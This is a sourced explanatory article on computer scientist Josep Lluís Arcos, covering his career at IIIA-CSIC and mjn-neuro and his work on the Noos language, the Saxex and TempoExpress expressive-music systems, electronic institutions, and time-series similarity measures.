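# Josep Lluís Arcos: his career in artificial intelligence at IIIA-CSIC and mjn-neuro

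## What posts has Josep Lluís Arcos held, and has he directed the institute?

Josep Lluís Arcos (born 1968) is a Catalan computer scientist who works on machine learning. He spent more than two decades at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Bellaterra, near Barcelona, where he ran a technology transfer unit and later a research department. There is no sign that he ever directed the institute as a whole. Since March 2023 he has been chief scientific officer of mjn-neuro, which makes an earpiece meant to warn people of epileptic seizures. His research began with programming languages for representing knowledge, moved to software for expressive musical performance, and later focused on time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as a sound recording or a brain signal.

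### The institute and its research grades

The institute, IIIA-CSIC, is part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), a state body that employs the institute's permanent researchers. Its director, Carles Sierra, traces it in *Message from the Director* to a small group that started work in 1985. The institute itself dates from 1994, when the group moved from a research centre in Blanes to a new building on the campus of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Looking back over 25 years, Sierra counted 60 researchers and engineers, including 20 doctoral students.

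The institute has grown a good deal since then. IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2024* lists 97 full-time staff and a budget of about 4.9 million euros, more than half of it tied to research projects. The institute's three research areas are machine learning, reasoning and logic, and multiagent systems (programs that act on their own and interact with one another). A separate unit handles technology transfer.

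CSIC's permanent researchers hold one of three civil-service grades. From lowest to highest, these are tenured scientist (*científico titular*), scientific researcher (*investigador científico*) and research professor (*profesor de investigación*). Researchers reach these grades through competitions, some open and some limited to existing staff.

Pay rises gradually with rank. In July 2025 the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Spain's official gazette, listed a new tenured scientist at level 27 of the civil service's 30 levels, with a yearly post supplement of 7,728 euros. The Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025) of 19 June listed a new scientific researcher at level 28, with a supplement of 11,939.62 euros. The Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025) of 11 December listed a new research professor at level 29, with 16,429.42 euros.

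The English title "research professor" refers to the top CSIC grade, not a university chair. Arcos translates the middle grade as "research scientist", which sounds like a general term for anyone who does research.

Rank also does not show who runs a group. Jesús Cerquides, Jordi Levy and Marco Schorlemmer headed the institute's research groups in 2024, and IIIA-CSIC's online staff list, *Staff & Students*, lists all three as scientific researchers. Enric Plaza, a research professor who ranked above all three, was an ordinary member of Cerquides's group. Claims that somebody was "director" and that they were "research professor" therefore need separate evidence.

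### Degrees, and a permanent post in 2000

Most of the dates given here for Arcos's career come from the CV on his own website. He was born in Callús, in the Bages district of Catalonia, and earned a degree in computer science from the Technical University of Catalonia in Barcelona in 1991. He earned a master's degree from the same faculty a year later, for which he designed and built a compiler for MILORD II, a language for assembling a knowledge base (a store of facts and rules that a program can reason with) module by module.

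In 1996 he earned a second master's degree, in music creation and sound technology, from Pompeu Fabra University, with a thesis on Saxex, a system for generating expressive saxophone performances. In 1997 he completed his doctorate at the Technical University under Plaza's supervision. His doctoral thesis was on Noos, a language for building programs that both solve problems and learn.

The CV lists no post between his doctorate and 2000. On 10 August 2000 the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2000) published an order, dated 17 July, that made "Arcos Rosell, Josep Lluís" a career civil servant in the grade of tenured scientist. He was 32. The ministry had announced the competition the previous December, and examining boards filled the places by speciality, with one successful candidate in artificial intelligence. The order gave Arcos's formal posting as CSIC's presidency in Madrid, followed by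 the institute in brackets, and used the same format for dozens of other appointees.

The date and grade both match his CV. This is reassuring about the CV's overall reliability, because there is little other evidence for several of the later posts.

### Technology transfer, visits abroad and a department

Arcos headed the Technological Development Unit (UDT-IA) from 2002 to 2007. The unit exists to promote innovation and to get the institute's research used elsewhere. According to AIhub's *Josep Lluís Arcos*, an undated profile on a website of the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence, he also created the unit. The profile and the CV agree on the years, but that may not be strong confirmation, because short profiles are often based on a biography supplied by the subject.

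According to his AIhub profile, Arcos also co-founded WeAR Technologies, a spin-off, and collaborated with iSoco and Strands, two companies that came out of the institute. The profile gives no dates for this work and does not describe what he did for iSoco or Strands, so it is unclear how much of it he did during his years at the transfer unit. His CV does not include the three companies in its list of posts. AIhub also reports that he has worked on more than 50 basic research and technology transfer projects and led 20 of them.

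He made at least two research visits abroad. In 2005, while still head of the unit, he was a visiting researcher at Indiana University with David B. Leake, a specialist in case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by retrieving similar solved ones and adapting their solutions. In 2012 he visited Montreal, where his hosts were Robert J. Zatorre at the Montreal Neurological Institute of McGill University and Marcelo M. Wanderley at the Centre for Interdisciplinary Research in Music Media and Technology.

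Between those trips, Arcos was promoted. His CV lists him as a tenured scientist until 2009 and a research scientist from then on. That spring, under *Orden CIN/1475/2009, de 20 de mayo* (2009), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, CSIC promoted a large group of its staff to scientific researcher, including Pedro Meseguer, a colleague of Arcos at the institute. It is unclear whether Arcos was promoted in the same round, because the evidence for his promotion is his CV and the institute's staff list, and neither gives a day or an order number.

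At some point he also headed the institute's Department of Machine Learning. The dates of this post are harder to establish than those of his others, because the only source is an undated AIhub profile that uses the present tense ("he heads"). The profile mentions the Montreal visits, so it was written in 2012 or later. By 2024 Cerquides headed the department, now called Learning Systems. If Arcos left the institute in February 2023, as his CV states, he was head at some point between about 2012 and early 2023, and may have started earlier. AIhub still had the old text online in 2026, so its present tense is not evidence that he heads the department now.

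By his own account, Arcos started as chief scientific officer at mjn-neuro in March 2023. He coordinates the team that develops algorithms for detecting epileptic seizures early.

### Who directed the institute

Ramon López de Mántaras, a specialist in machine learning and in AI applied to music, was director in 2017. Carles Sierra, who works on software agents, succeeded him in 2019, according to *Carles Sierra*, a short biography on the website of Fundació Bofill, a Catalan education foundation. The handover happened by 4 June that year, when CSIC issued *De los robots autónomos a la automatización del trabajo* (2019), a press release announcing a public debate on AI. It lists Sierra as director and López de Mántaras as a research professor.

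However, another notice from that year still lists Sierra as vice-director. It is *ACM SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award*, in which IFAAMAS, an international foundation for research on autonomous agents, announced a prize he won in 2019. The simplest explanation is that the foundation wrote the text before the change or took it from a slightly outdated biography. Either way, the notice is evidence that Sierra was vice-director before he became director.

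He has been director ever since. He signed the 2024 annual report as director, and CSIC named him in that role in its artificial intelligence strategy of July 2026.

This rules Arcos out as director from mid-2019 onwards and makes it very unlikely that he held the post between 2017 and 2019. The evidence for the years before 2017 is less direct. He was finishing his doctorate in 1997 and had no permanent post until 2000, so he is very unlikely to have directed the institute in its early years. For the years after that, the main evidence is his own CV, which lists a unit headship and three research visits but no directorship.

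Arcos's one-page CV doesn't mention directing the institute, which suggests that he never did. The CV is incomplete, since it leaves out his headship of the machine learning department, but a researcher would be much less likely to omit having run the whole institute.

It is less certain whether Arcos has been vice-director. Two people are known to have held that post, and both later became director. López de Mántaras was deputy director at one time, according to *Ramon López de Mántaras*, an undated biography from Fundación Bankinter, a Spanish bank's foundation, and Sierra held the post until his promotion. It is unclear who has been Sierra's deputy since 2019. For nearly four of those years, Arcos was a senior member of the institute with experience of running parts of it. No record of him as vice-director has turned up, but that does not prove he never served. A complete run of the institute's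 organisation charts would settle the question.

In December 2026 the institute's staff list placed Arcos one grade below research professor. The list had seven research professors, including Plaza and Sierra.

On his website, Arcos calls himself Scientific Director at mjn-neuro, a private company. Further down the page, he lists the same job as chief scientific officer. The word "director" appears only this once in his biography, and readers who know him mainly as an IIIA-CSIC researcher could easily think it refers to a post at the institute.

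### Is he still on the institute's staff?

Sources conflict on Arcos's present position. According to his own CV, his post at the institute ended in February 2023 and his post at the company began the next month. But IIIA-CSIC's staff list still included him in 2026. The Catalan version, *Personal i estudiants*, listed him as "Scientific Researcher" by February, and the English version still listed him under "Scientific Staff", with a telephone extension, on 3 December.

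The 2024 annual report supports the CV. It lists the members of the Learning Systems group by name, including doctoral students and an honorary member, López de Mántaras, but does not list Arcos, who once headed the department.

The group's projects are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Arcos lists two European projects among his recent work, one on the biology of egg cells (EUROVA) and one on indoor air and health (K-HEALTHinAIR). Both appear in the 2024 report with Cerquides as principal investigator, but Cerquides may have led them from the start.

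The institute edits its online staff list, so the list cannot simply be dismissed as out of date. Sara Ugolini and Francesc Esteva, who were both in the logic group in the 2024 report, were no longer listed by December 2026, and the website has separate pages for alumni and past personnel. An entry may remain on the staff list by oversight or because the person still has a formal tie to the institute, and the list does not show which.

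When Arcos became a tenured scientist in 2000, a Spanish law of 1984 required him and the other appointees to declare that they did no private work that was incompatible with the post or needed official clearance. A civil servant on active duty therefore cannot take just any company job on the side. But the wording implies that some outside work is allowed with clearance, so holding a public and a private post at the same time does not appear to be ruled out.

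A document stating his administrative position after February 2023, such as a gazette notice or a dated personal page at the institute, would resolve the conflict. Without one, it is safe to say only that Arcos has described himself as working for mjn-neuro since March 2023, and that IIIA-CSIC still included him on its public list of scientific staff in December 2026. His own account is the better guide to his day-to-day work, and the 2024 report agrees with it. Neither source is enough to establish his legal status as a civil servant.

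### Public statements on AI

Arcos's CV and his AIhub profile cover his research and posts, but contain no opinion of his on the risks, ethics or regulation of AI. He may have expressed one by signing the Barcelona Declaration, a 2017 manifesto on the proper use of AI that López de Mántaras promoted with the AI researcher Luc Steels, but whether he signed it is an open question. In the CSIC press release of June 2019, López de Mántaras described existing systems as competent at particular tasks but without understanding, and he thought it a mistake to replace people with fully autonomous machines. Their many years as colleagues are not evidence that Arcos agrees with him.

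## What did he build in his doctorate and his research on music?

Arcos used Noos, the language from his doctorate, to write Saxex, which turns an inexpressive saxophone recording into an expressive one. In the 2000s he and his doctoral student Maarten Grachten followed Saxex with TempoExpress, which changes the tempo of a recording and is designed to keep the playing natural. Both programs use case-based reasoning.

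### Noos

In the early 1990s, engineers typically built expert systems by drawing up a model of what human specialists knew and turning it into a program. They sometimes used machine learning to help with the model, but the finished program did not learn. In *The Noos Representation Language*, the printed version of his thesis, Arcos (1998) proposed leaving part of the learning until the program was in use. Other systems already combined problem solving with learning, but he found them too restrictive. Soar, one of the best known, had a single built-in learning mechanism, and adding others was difficult.

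Everything in Noos is a "feature term", a record with named slots. In ordinary logical notation, an item's position determines its meaning, so person(Peter, 28, butcher, greek) needs all four items in the right order. In Noos, a programmer can describe Janet by only her name and profession, then add a spouse later. A programmer can also build new terms from old ones, for example by defining a car in general, then a particular model, then Peter's car. Each definition reuses whatever it does not replace from the previous one.

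Problem-solving methods are feature terms too. The slots of a method are its subtasks, and each subtask can have its own method with further subtasks. For example, a general method for diagnosis first detects a complaint, then generates hypotheses, then discriminates between them. Since facts and methods have the same form, a program can examine its own methods with the same commands it uses to look up Peter's age.

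"Reflective" here mostly means that a program has access to a description of itself and can change what it does by changing that description. A term in Noos can have a "metalevel", a second term that lists the methods available for filling each slot of the first. When a slot has neither a value nor a method, the program has reached an impasse, and control passes to the metalevel. The program then collects candidate methods, ranks them if it has grounds for a preference, and tries the best one. If that fails, it tries the next. Arcos and Plaza (1995), in *Reflection in Noos*, had already described this cycle and expressed it in a formal logic for reflective systems.

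The other main part of Noos is memory. Each time a Noos program solves a problem, it stores the whole episode, including the problem data, the subtasks and the method that succeeded at each one. Plaza, his supervisor, wrote in the foreword that solving a problem in Noos means building a model as well as returning an answer. Learning needs no special mechanism, because a learning method is just a method that reads old episodes.

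A small example in the thesis involves cars that will not start. Karl's car has a good battery and an empty tank, and the program has no method for diagnosing it. It searches its memory and finds Peter's car, which had a low battery, and Carol's, which had run out of petrol. Peter's explanation fails because Karl's battery is fine. Carol's explanation depends on whether the tank is empty, which the program worked out from her petrol gauge, but there is no gauge reading for Karl's car. So the program searches again for another way to tell that a tank is empty, and finds one in Peter's case, which uses the level in the tank directly. The program combines this method with Carol's explanation to diagnose that Karl has no petrol, which it could not have done from either case alone.

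Noos supports two other kinds of learning. Inductive methods compare several examples and keep the most specific description that fits all of them. Analytical methods take one solved problem and build a shortcut from it. In the thesis's example, a program recognises a cup by working out whether an object is stable, liftable and an open vessel, each of which takes further inference. It then uses one solved case to build a new method that checks directly for a flat bottom, a handle, light weight and a hollow that points upwards.

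Arcos restricted Noos to symbolic learning, which excludes neural networks. Its inductive methods could generalise over descriptions but not yet over methods, and a person had to decide which features of a problem mattered.

The main evidence for Noos is what people built with it. CHROMA recommended ways to purify proteins, SPIN identified marine sponges, and SHAM harmonised Catalan folk songs. Several people at the institute wrote these programs, so Arcos was not the only one who could use the language. This is weaker evidence than a test against a rival language would have been, because his colleagues could ask him for help. In his preface, Arcos thanks one of them, Eva Armengol, for putting up with the changes he kept making before the language was stable.

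### Saxex

Musicians almost never play a score exactly as written. They stress some notes, delay others and add vibrato, and they find it hard to say what rules they follow. López de Mántaras and Arcos (2002), in *AI and Music*, argued that this difficulty seriously limited earlier programs based on explicit rules. People learn expressive playing by observation and imitation, so the two proposed using recordings of human players directly as examples.

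*SaxEx* (Arcos, López de Mántaras and Serra, 1997) is the fullest short account of the program. Xavier Serra, of Pompeu Fabra University, worked on spectral modeling synthesis, the sound techniques used at the start and end of the process. These split a sound into a noisy remainder and pure tones that change over time. Software can then measure and alter properties such as loudness and vibrato, and put the sound back together.

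Saxex takes as input a score with melody and chords, and a recording of a saxophonist playing the phrase with as little expression as possible. Its memory holds other recordings by a tenor saxophonist, who played four jazz ballads ("All of Me", "Autumn Leaves", "Misty" and "My One and Only Love") with varying degrees of expression. Each stored case contains the score, a musical analysis, and a description of how the player performed each note.

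That description is fairly coarse. It gives loudness one of five labels, relative to the phrase's average, and does the same for local changes of tempo (rubato) and for articulation, which runs from smoothly joined to sharply separated notes. Vibrato has two five-step scales, one for speed and one for depth. The program also records two effects typical of the saxophone, sliding up to a note from below and starting it with a breathier sound.

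Saxex uses musical analysis to determine which notes count as similar, because two notes of the same pitch may have different roles in a melody. The analysis relies on two theories of how people hear music. Eugene Narmour's theory sorts short runs of notes into eight basic patterns, according to what a listener expects to come next. Fred Lerdahl and Ray Jackendoff's theory arranges a melody in a hierarchy, with some notes more important than others and with passages of tension and relaxation.

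The program then works through the phrase one note at a time. For each note, it identifies the relevant features, searches for recorded notes that share them, and ranks the results by criteria such as duration, harmonic stability and melodic direction. It copies the treatment of the best match. If several matches tie, it uses the most common treatment among them, and if there is still a tie, it chooses at random. It then stores the solved note for later use.

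In the thesis, Arcos follows one note through these steps, an A on a strong beat that begins a descending run, which Narmour's theory calls a "process". Saxex takes the note's role in its pattern as the relevant feature and looks for other notes that begin a process. It finds a C that starts a descending run and an E that starts a rising one, and chooses the C because its run also descends. If, for example, the saxophonist had played that C louder than average, with some vibrato, and joined closely to the next note, Saxex would give the A the same three labels, and the synthesis software would alter the sound to match.

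Saxex's results on the first phrase of "Autumn Leaves" are recognisably musical. The opening notes rise in pitch, and Saxex makes them grow from soft to loud by the fourth note. It delays the fifth note, stretches the sixth and shortens the seventh. It also adds vibrato to long notes as they fade and makes rising passages smoother.

It is hard to say how good the program was overall. In one set of experiments, Arcos and his colleagues used three expressive performances of some phrases to generate another phrase of the same piece. In a second set, they used performances of one piece to generate phrases of another. In both sets, the program found sensible precedents, such as other long notes or other rising lines. This tested retrieval, and a program could retrieve well and still produce a dull performance. They judged the resulting sound "comparable to a human performance", especially in loudness,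 rubato and vibrato, but said that articulation and attack needed more work. They reported no listening test, though *A Case-Based Reasoning system for generating expressive performances* refers readers to a web page with before-and-after recordings so that they can judge for themselves.

The approach was new as far as its authors knew. Gerhard Widmer had already written a program that learned expressive playing from examples, but it covered only loudness and rubato on an electronic piano. Saxex handled more kinds of expression on an instrument with a richer range, and it took one sound file as input and produced another. The work won the Swets & Zeitlinger Distinguished Paper Award at the 1997 International Computer Music Conference. AIhub describes Arcos as co-recipient of several awards but does not name them.

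Loudness varies continuously, so five labels describe it only crudely. The 1997 paper suggested using fuzzy sets, which allow a note to be partly "loud" and partly "very loud". *Combining AI Techniques to Perform Expressive Music by Imitation* (Arcos and López de Mántaras, 2000) reported an extended system that used fuzzy techniques. Later versions also let the user ask for a mood, such as tender or aggressive.

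### TempoExpress

The simplest way to slow down a recording is to lengthen everything in it by the same proportion, which engineers call uniform time stretching. Good software can do this with little loss of sound quality, but the result may not resemble what a musician would play at the slower tempo. In *A case based approach to expressivity-aware tempo transformation*, Grachten, Arcos and López de Mántaras (2006) tried to make the result closer to a musician's performance. Grachten's doctoral thesis, *Expressivity-aware Tempo Transformations of Music Performances Using Case Based Reasoning* (2006), which Arcos supervised, covered the same project.

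They recorded a professional saxophonist playing four jazz standards, each at about twelve tempos. This gave them 170 performances of 14 phrases, or 4,256 notes. The recordings confirmed that players change more than the length of the notes when the tempo changes. The saxophonist added more ornaments at slower tempos and more often merged several written notes into one at faster ones.

To learn from such changes, the program first has to work out which played notes correspond to which written ones. It looks for the cheapest way of turning the score into the performance, where each type of change has a cost. If $d_{i,j}$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ written notes with the first $j$ played notes, then

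$$d_{i,j} = \min_{K,L}\left(d_{i-K,\,j-L} + w_{K,L}\right)$$

Here $w_{K,L}$ is the penalty for treating the last $K$ written notes and the last $L$ played notes as a single event. With $K=1$ and $L=0$, the player has left out a note, and with $K=2$ and $L=1$, the player has merged two notes into one. Tuning the penalties reduced the share of wrong annotations from about 13% to about 3%, measured against annotations corrected by hand.

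Given a new phrase, TempoExpress finds stored phrases that have a similar melodic outline and that the saxophonist had played at close to both the old and the new tempo. It splits the melodies into segments of about five notes and matches the segments. Suppose the saxophonist played a note in a stored segment plainly at a fast tempo but put a short ornament before it at a slow one. If the matching note in the new recording is plain at the fast tempo, the program adds an ornament when slowing it down. Where it finds no usable match, it uses uniform stretching. On its own, the method for comparing melodies came first in the symbolic melodic similarity task of MIREX 2005, a contest for music retrieval systems.

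### Testing TempoExpress

In the main test, Grachten and his colleagues took pairs of recordings of the same segment at different tempos. The program converted one recording to the tempo of the other, and they measured how far the result was from what the saxophonist had played. They did this 6,364 times, each time removing the phrase in question from the program's memory, and ran the same test with uniform stretching.

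When slowing music down, TempoExpress had an average distance of 0.0760 from the human performance, about 3% less than uniform stretching (0.0786). When speeding it up, uniform stretching was very slightly better, at 0.0785 compared with 0.0791 for TempoExpress. One likely reason is a shortage of examples, since only one of the four songs had recordings above 220 beats per minute.

In *TempoExpress*, a conference paper from the same year, Grachten, Arcos and López de Mántaras (2006) called the approach superior to uniform stretching. The figures in the journal article support that only for slowing down, and the gain is small. The gain was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this probably overstates the evidence, because the thousands of comparisons reuse the same 170 performances by one player. The test may also have been a little easy, because jazz standards repeat themselves and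 removing one phrase from memory could leave a close variant from the same song.

A more basic difficulty is defining "distance". Two good saxophonists would play the same phrase differently, and this measure would count the difference as an error. Listeners can also notice small numerical differences but miss larger ones. Grachten and colleagues recognised both problems and addressed the second with a web survey. Listeners heard a plain version of a short melody and two altered versions, and chose the altered one that was closer to the plain version. The researchers then adjusted their distance measure to agree with the answers.

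Ninety-two people answered about eight questions each. Of the 66 questions, the researchers kept the 20 that had at least ten answers and at least 70% agreement. They fitted ten parameters to these 20 questions, and the best settings predicted between 70% and 85% of the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested the measure on the same questions they had used to fit the parameters, so it might do worse on new ones.

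The researchers dropped questions on which listeners disagreed, so the measure reflects only differences that most people hear in the same way. The survey also asked about similarity, and listeners can find two performances alike without thinking either is good. The test can therefore show that TempoExpress came slightly closer to one saxophonist's habits at slower tempos, but not that people would prefer the result.

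The authors said they would prefer to have listeners evaluate the converted recordings. This was impractical on a large scale at the time because inserting new notes into the audio still needed manual work, so the main test compared written descriptions of the notes instead.

### Violins, the ney and guitars

After 2006, Arcos continued to study expressive playing on other instruments. In *Using Expressive Trends for Identifying Violin Performers*, Molina-Solana, Arcos and Gómez (2008) used violinists' expressive habits to work out who was playing. In *Characterization of Embellishments in Ney Performances of Makam Music in Turkey*, Özaslan, Serra and Arcos (2012) studied how musicians ornament music on the ney, an end-blown reed flute.

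Arcos's website also lists guitarLab, a study of expressivity in nylon-string guitars, and PRAISE, a project on social tools for music education. In *Playing with Cases*, López de Mántaras (2012) described the group's work in progress, which combined recordings with information about the musician's gestures because people play music with their bodies.

Saxex and TempoExpress are now part of the field's history. Programs that generate music today are mostly neural networks trained on very large collections of recordings, whereas Saxex used four ballads. Because it had so few examples and copied each decision from a particular recorded note, a researcher could at least trace why it had played a phrase the way it did.

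## What did his research on software agents and time series contribute?

While working on music, Arcos also helped build electronic institutions, computer environments where software agents interact under explicit, enforced rules. He later turned to time series. In 2014 he and Joan Serrà, a colleague at the institute, compared ways of measuring how similar two series are and found that a little-used measure was slightly more accurate than the standard one. In a larger comparison two years later, that measure had almost no advantage, and the most accurate methods today work differently.

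### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution controls the messages that software agents exchange, but not how they make decisions. An auction house, for example, could use one to admit agents that bid for their owners, even if different companies wrote the agents and the auction house can't inspect their code or assume that they will follow the rules.

The idea of electronic institutions came from a group at the institute. Pablo Noriega wrote about auctions between agents in 1997, Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar and Marc Esteva developed the approach in later work, and Carles Sierra also worked on it. Arcos was first author of *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2004), which describes both the theory and the software. He also wrote a two-page conference paper with five colleagues, *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic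 Institutions* (Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2004).

Every agent in an institution has a role, and all agents in the same role have the same rights and duties. Only the institution's staff agents can take internal roles, such as auctioneer. Agents from outside take external roles, such as buyer. The designers can make two roles incompatible, so that no agent holds both at once.

Agents can act only by sending messages. Each message has a type (such as a request, declaration or promise), a sender, a receiver, a time and content that must use the institution's agreed vocabulary.

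A scene is one kind of conversation, such as a bidding round. Its designers draw it as a graph whose points are stages and whose arrows are the messages or timeouts that lead from one stage to the next. In an English auction, for example, a bid counts only if it is higher than the last one. The scene also sets how many agents can take each role and when they can enter or leave. Scenes are linked in a network, so a buyer may have to go through an admission scene before reaching the auction room.

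Norms create duties that carry over from one scene to another. If an agent sends a certain message under certain conditions, it must send another message later. For instance, a winning bid could oblige a buyer to pay in a settlement scene.

A program called AMELI enforces the institution's rules while it is running. It gives each outside agent a "governor", software that all the agent's messages pass through. If the highest bid is 50 euros and an agent offers 45, whether because of a bug or as a trick, the governor rejects the offer and the auction continues unaffected.

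Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions, because software can block a message but can't make an agent send one. AMELI tracks each agent's obligations. Before the institution opens, the design tool ISLANDER checks that agents can reach the scenes where they must meet those obligations, and that they can't get stuck on the way. The institution also can't control what happens outside it, so a governor couldn't detect two buyers agreeing by telephone not to bid against each other.

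Arcos and colleagues applied the approach to fish auctions on the Mediterranean coast. The price in these auctions drops by four quotes a second until somebody bids. The winner can take some of the boxes in a lot, and the rest go back on sale. Buyers had to attend each auction house in person or send a representative. The group's system, MASFIT, connected several auction houses so that software agents could bid in all of them at once, with the same information as the people in the room. Each auction house still decided which buyers to admit. The group expected sellers to get higher prices because more buyers would compete, but this was not a measured effect.

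### Institutions that change their own rules

Fixed rules can stop working well when the agents change their behaviour. Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar had proposed "autonomic" institutions, which adjust their own rules to meet set goals. In *Engineering Autonomic Electronic Institutions* (2008), Arcos, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Rosell extended the group's software to support these institutions.

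Each goal is a range for something the institution can measure. If $V$ is the list of measured values, a typical goal has the form

$$g_i(V) \in [m_i, M_i]$$

where $g_i$ is a quantity calculated from those values, and $m_i$ and $M_i$ are its lowest and highest acceptable levels. When a quantity leaves its range, staff agents can change the norms or the routes between scenes. They can't change the roles or the vocabulary.

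The example is an electricity market based on Spain's. Producers and consumers trade power for half-hour periods in two rounds, and a system operator then corrects any remaining mismatch between supply and demand. The goals are to avoid shortages, limit overproduction and keep the price reasonable, which on a winter working day means roughly 30 to 70 euros per megawatt-hour. Producers must also guarantee a reserve equal to 10% of their output.

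If the market draws on this reserve, the operator first checks whether the cause is just a daily peak in demand. If the mismatch between supply and demand persists, the operator changes the rules to bring more producers into the second round of trading. When there is too much power, it discourages them from joining that round or changes how far ahead they forecast demand. It can also raise or lower penalties to correct prices.

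The policies are sensible, but Arcos and colleagues gave no measurements of how well they worked, even in simulation. The policies for shortages and overproduction also assume that traders act rationally, which fits poorly with a system designed for agents of unknown quality. The paper's main contribution is the software for building and testing such markets. In the acknowledgements, Arcos and colleagues thank the development team of his former technology transfer unit.

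### Dynamic time warping

Saxex and TempoExpress both relied on finding stored examples similar to a new problem. For a raw series of measurements, such as a heartbeat trace, a program needs a numerical measure of similarity. The simplest is Euclidean distance, which compares the first value with the first, the second with the second, and so on. For $x = (0,1,2,2)$ and $y = (0,0,1,2)$ it gives

$$\sqrt{0^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2} = \sqrt{2}$$

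But the two series have the same shape, and $y$ just starts to rise one step later. Dynamic time warping (DTW), which engineers developed for speech recognition in the 1970s, allows for this by stretching the series locally. It fills in a grid in which $D_{i,j}$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ values of $x$ with the first $j$ values of $y$:

$$D_{i,j} = (x_i - y_j)^2 + \min\{D_{i,j-1},\, D_{i-1,j},\, D_{i-1,j-1}\}$$

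The calculation starts from $D_{0,0} = 0$, with every other cell on the outer border set to infinity. For the two series above, the grid is:

| | $y_1 = 0$ | $y_2 = 0$ | $y_3 = 1$ | $y_4 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3 = 2$ | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_4 = 2$ | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The values $x_2$ and $y_3$ are both 1, so pairing them adds 0 to the distance. The smallest neighbouring total, in the cell up and to the left, is also 0, so the total in their cell is 0. The final distance, in the bottom right cell, is 0 too. The best alignment pairs the single 0 in $x$ with both 0s in $y$, the 1 with the 1, and both 2s in $x$ with the single 2 in $y$.

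Unrestricted stretching can hide a delay that matters. One remedy is to limit how far apart in time two paired values can be. Another is time-warped edit distance (TWED), which Pierre-François Marteau published in 2009. TWED adds a penalty $\lambda$ each time it skips a value, and a "stiffness" $\nu$ sets how heavily it penalizes pairing values from different times.

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the TWED between the same two series is 1.06. The alignment skips one value in each series, which adds 0.51 per skip, and matches two pairs of values that are one step apart, which adds 0.02 per pair. Without any stretching the distance would be 4, so the series are still similar under TWED, but not identical.

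### The 2014 comparison

In 2014, dynamic time warping (DTW) was the usual benchmark for measures of similarity between time series. Researchers often claimed to have outperformed it, but many of them used few data sets and no proper significance test. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Similarity Measures for Time Series Classification*, Serrà and Arcos (2014) aimed to test seven measures more carefully. They used all 45 data sets then in the UCR archive, a public collection kept at the University of California, Riverside.

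The test was nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new series the label of the most similar series already labelled. This is close to case-based reasoning in its simplest form. It suits the purpose because the result depends heavily on the similarity measure and there is little else to tune.

They split each data set into three parts, used two to choose the settings and the third for testing, and rotated the parts. They repeated this 20 times. Each measure with adjustable settings had 25 combinations to choose from, so none gained an advantage from extra tuning. They compared the measures using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses paired differences without assuming a bell curve, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

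The table below shows the results. The average ranks include a random baseline, which came last at 7.99. The mean error is the plain average of the error rates they list for the 45 data sets.

| Measure | Average rank | Data sets where it did best | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped edit distance (TWED) | 2.29 | 20 | 12.6% |
| Dynamic time warping (DTW) | 3.00 | 6 | 14.2% |
| Minimum jump costs | 3.04 | 5 | 14.2% |
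| Edit distance on real sequences | 3.42 | 7 | 14.4% |
| Euclidean distance | 4.40 | 2 | 18.7% |
| Fourier coefficients | 5.07 | 4 | 24.9% |
| Autoregressive model | 6.80 | 1 | 43.3% |

Across all the data sets, TWED was significantly better than every other measure. It beat DTW by 0.71 in average rank and about 1.6 percentage points of error. DTW, minimum jump costs and edit distance on real sequences did not differ significantly. Serrà and Arcos had invented minimum jump costs two years earlier. To their credit, they reported that it only tied with other measures, and they recommended someone else's measure as a future baseline.

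The best measure still depended on the data. On Trace, DTW made no errors, while Euclidean distance was wrong 16.9% of the time. On Beef, a small set of food spectra, TWED did worse than all six other measures.

TWED won on 20 individual data sets, but it was significantly ahead of all the other measures on only six. Four of these six are the X and Z channels of two collections of gesture recordings, and the other two come from handwritten words, so they are closer to three independent successes than to six.

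### What later comparisons found

The next large test gave TWED much less support. In *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016) tested 18 recent methods and standard benchmarks on 85 data sets, with 100 random splits of each. On average, TWED was only 0.37 percentage points more accurate than DTW, and the difference was not significant. Move-split-merge, a similar measure that Serrà and Arcos had not included, was 1.89 points more accurate than DTW, a significant difference.

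It is unclear why the two studies' results for TWED differ. The larger study had 40 more data sets, and its version of TWED squared the differences between values, whereas Serrà and Arcos used absolute differences. Either could have changed the result because TWED's original lead was so small. The safest reading is that TWED is at least as good as DTW on average and may be slightly better.

The 2016 study also made the choice of a single measure seem less important. COTE, which combines 35 classifiers, was clearly the most accurate method, beating DTW by 8.12 points. Bagnall and colleagues had invented COTE themselves and called the result "a little embarrassing", but they released their code so others could check it.

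TWED is still used, mostly as one part of such combinations. In *Bake off redux* (2023), Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall measured an accuracy of 75.6% for nearest-neighbour DTW on 112 data sets. The Elastic Ensemble, which takes a weighted vote among 11 nearest-neighbour classifiers, one of which uses TWED, reached 81.1%. Proximity Forest, which uses the same 11 distances in randomised decision trees, reached 83.7%.

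Other methods now perform much better than these. HIVE-COTE 2.0, a 2021 descendant of COTE, was still the strongest published method on the archive in 2025. In *CADENCE* (2026), it came first across 109 data sets with 88.95%. Hydra+MultiRocket, which runs many small filters over each series, was just behind at 88.18%.

A much faster method, RocketPFN, has since matched HIVE-COTE 2.0, with both averaging 90.0% on 92 data sets. RocketPFN (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) passes the output of random filters to TabPFN, a neural network already trained on millions of artificial tables. It needed no training on the new data and took a median of 30 seconds per split, while HIVE-COTE 2.0 can take hours or days to train on one data set.

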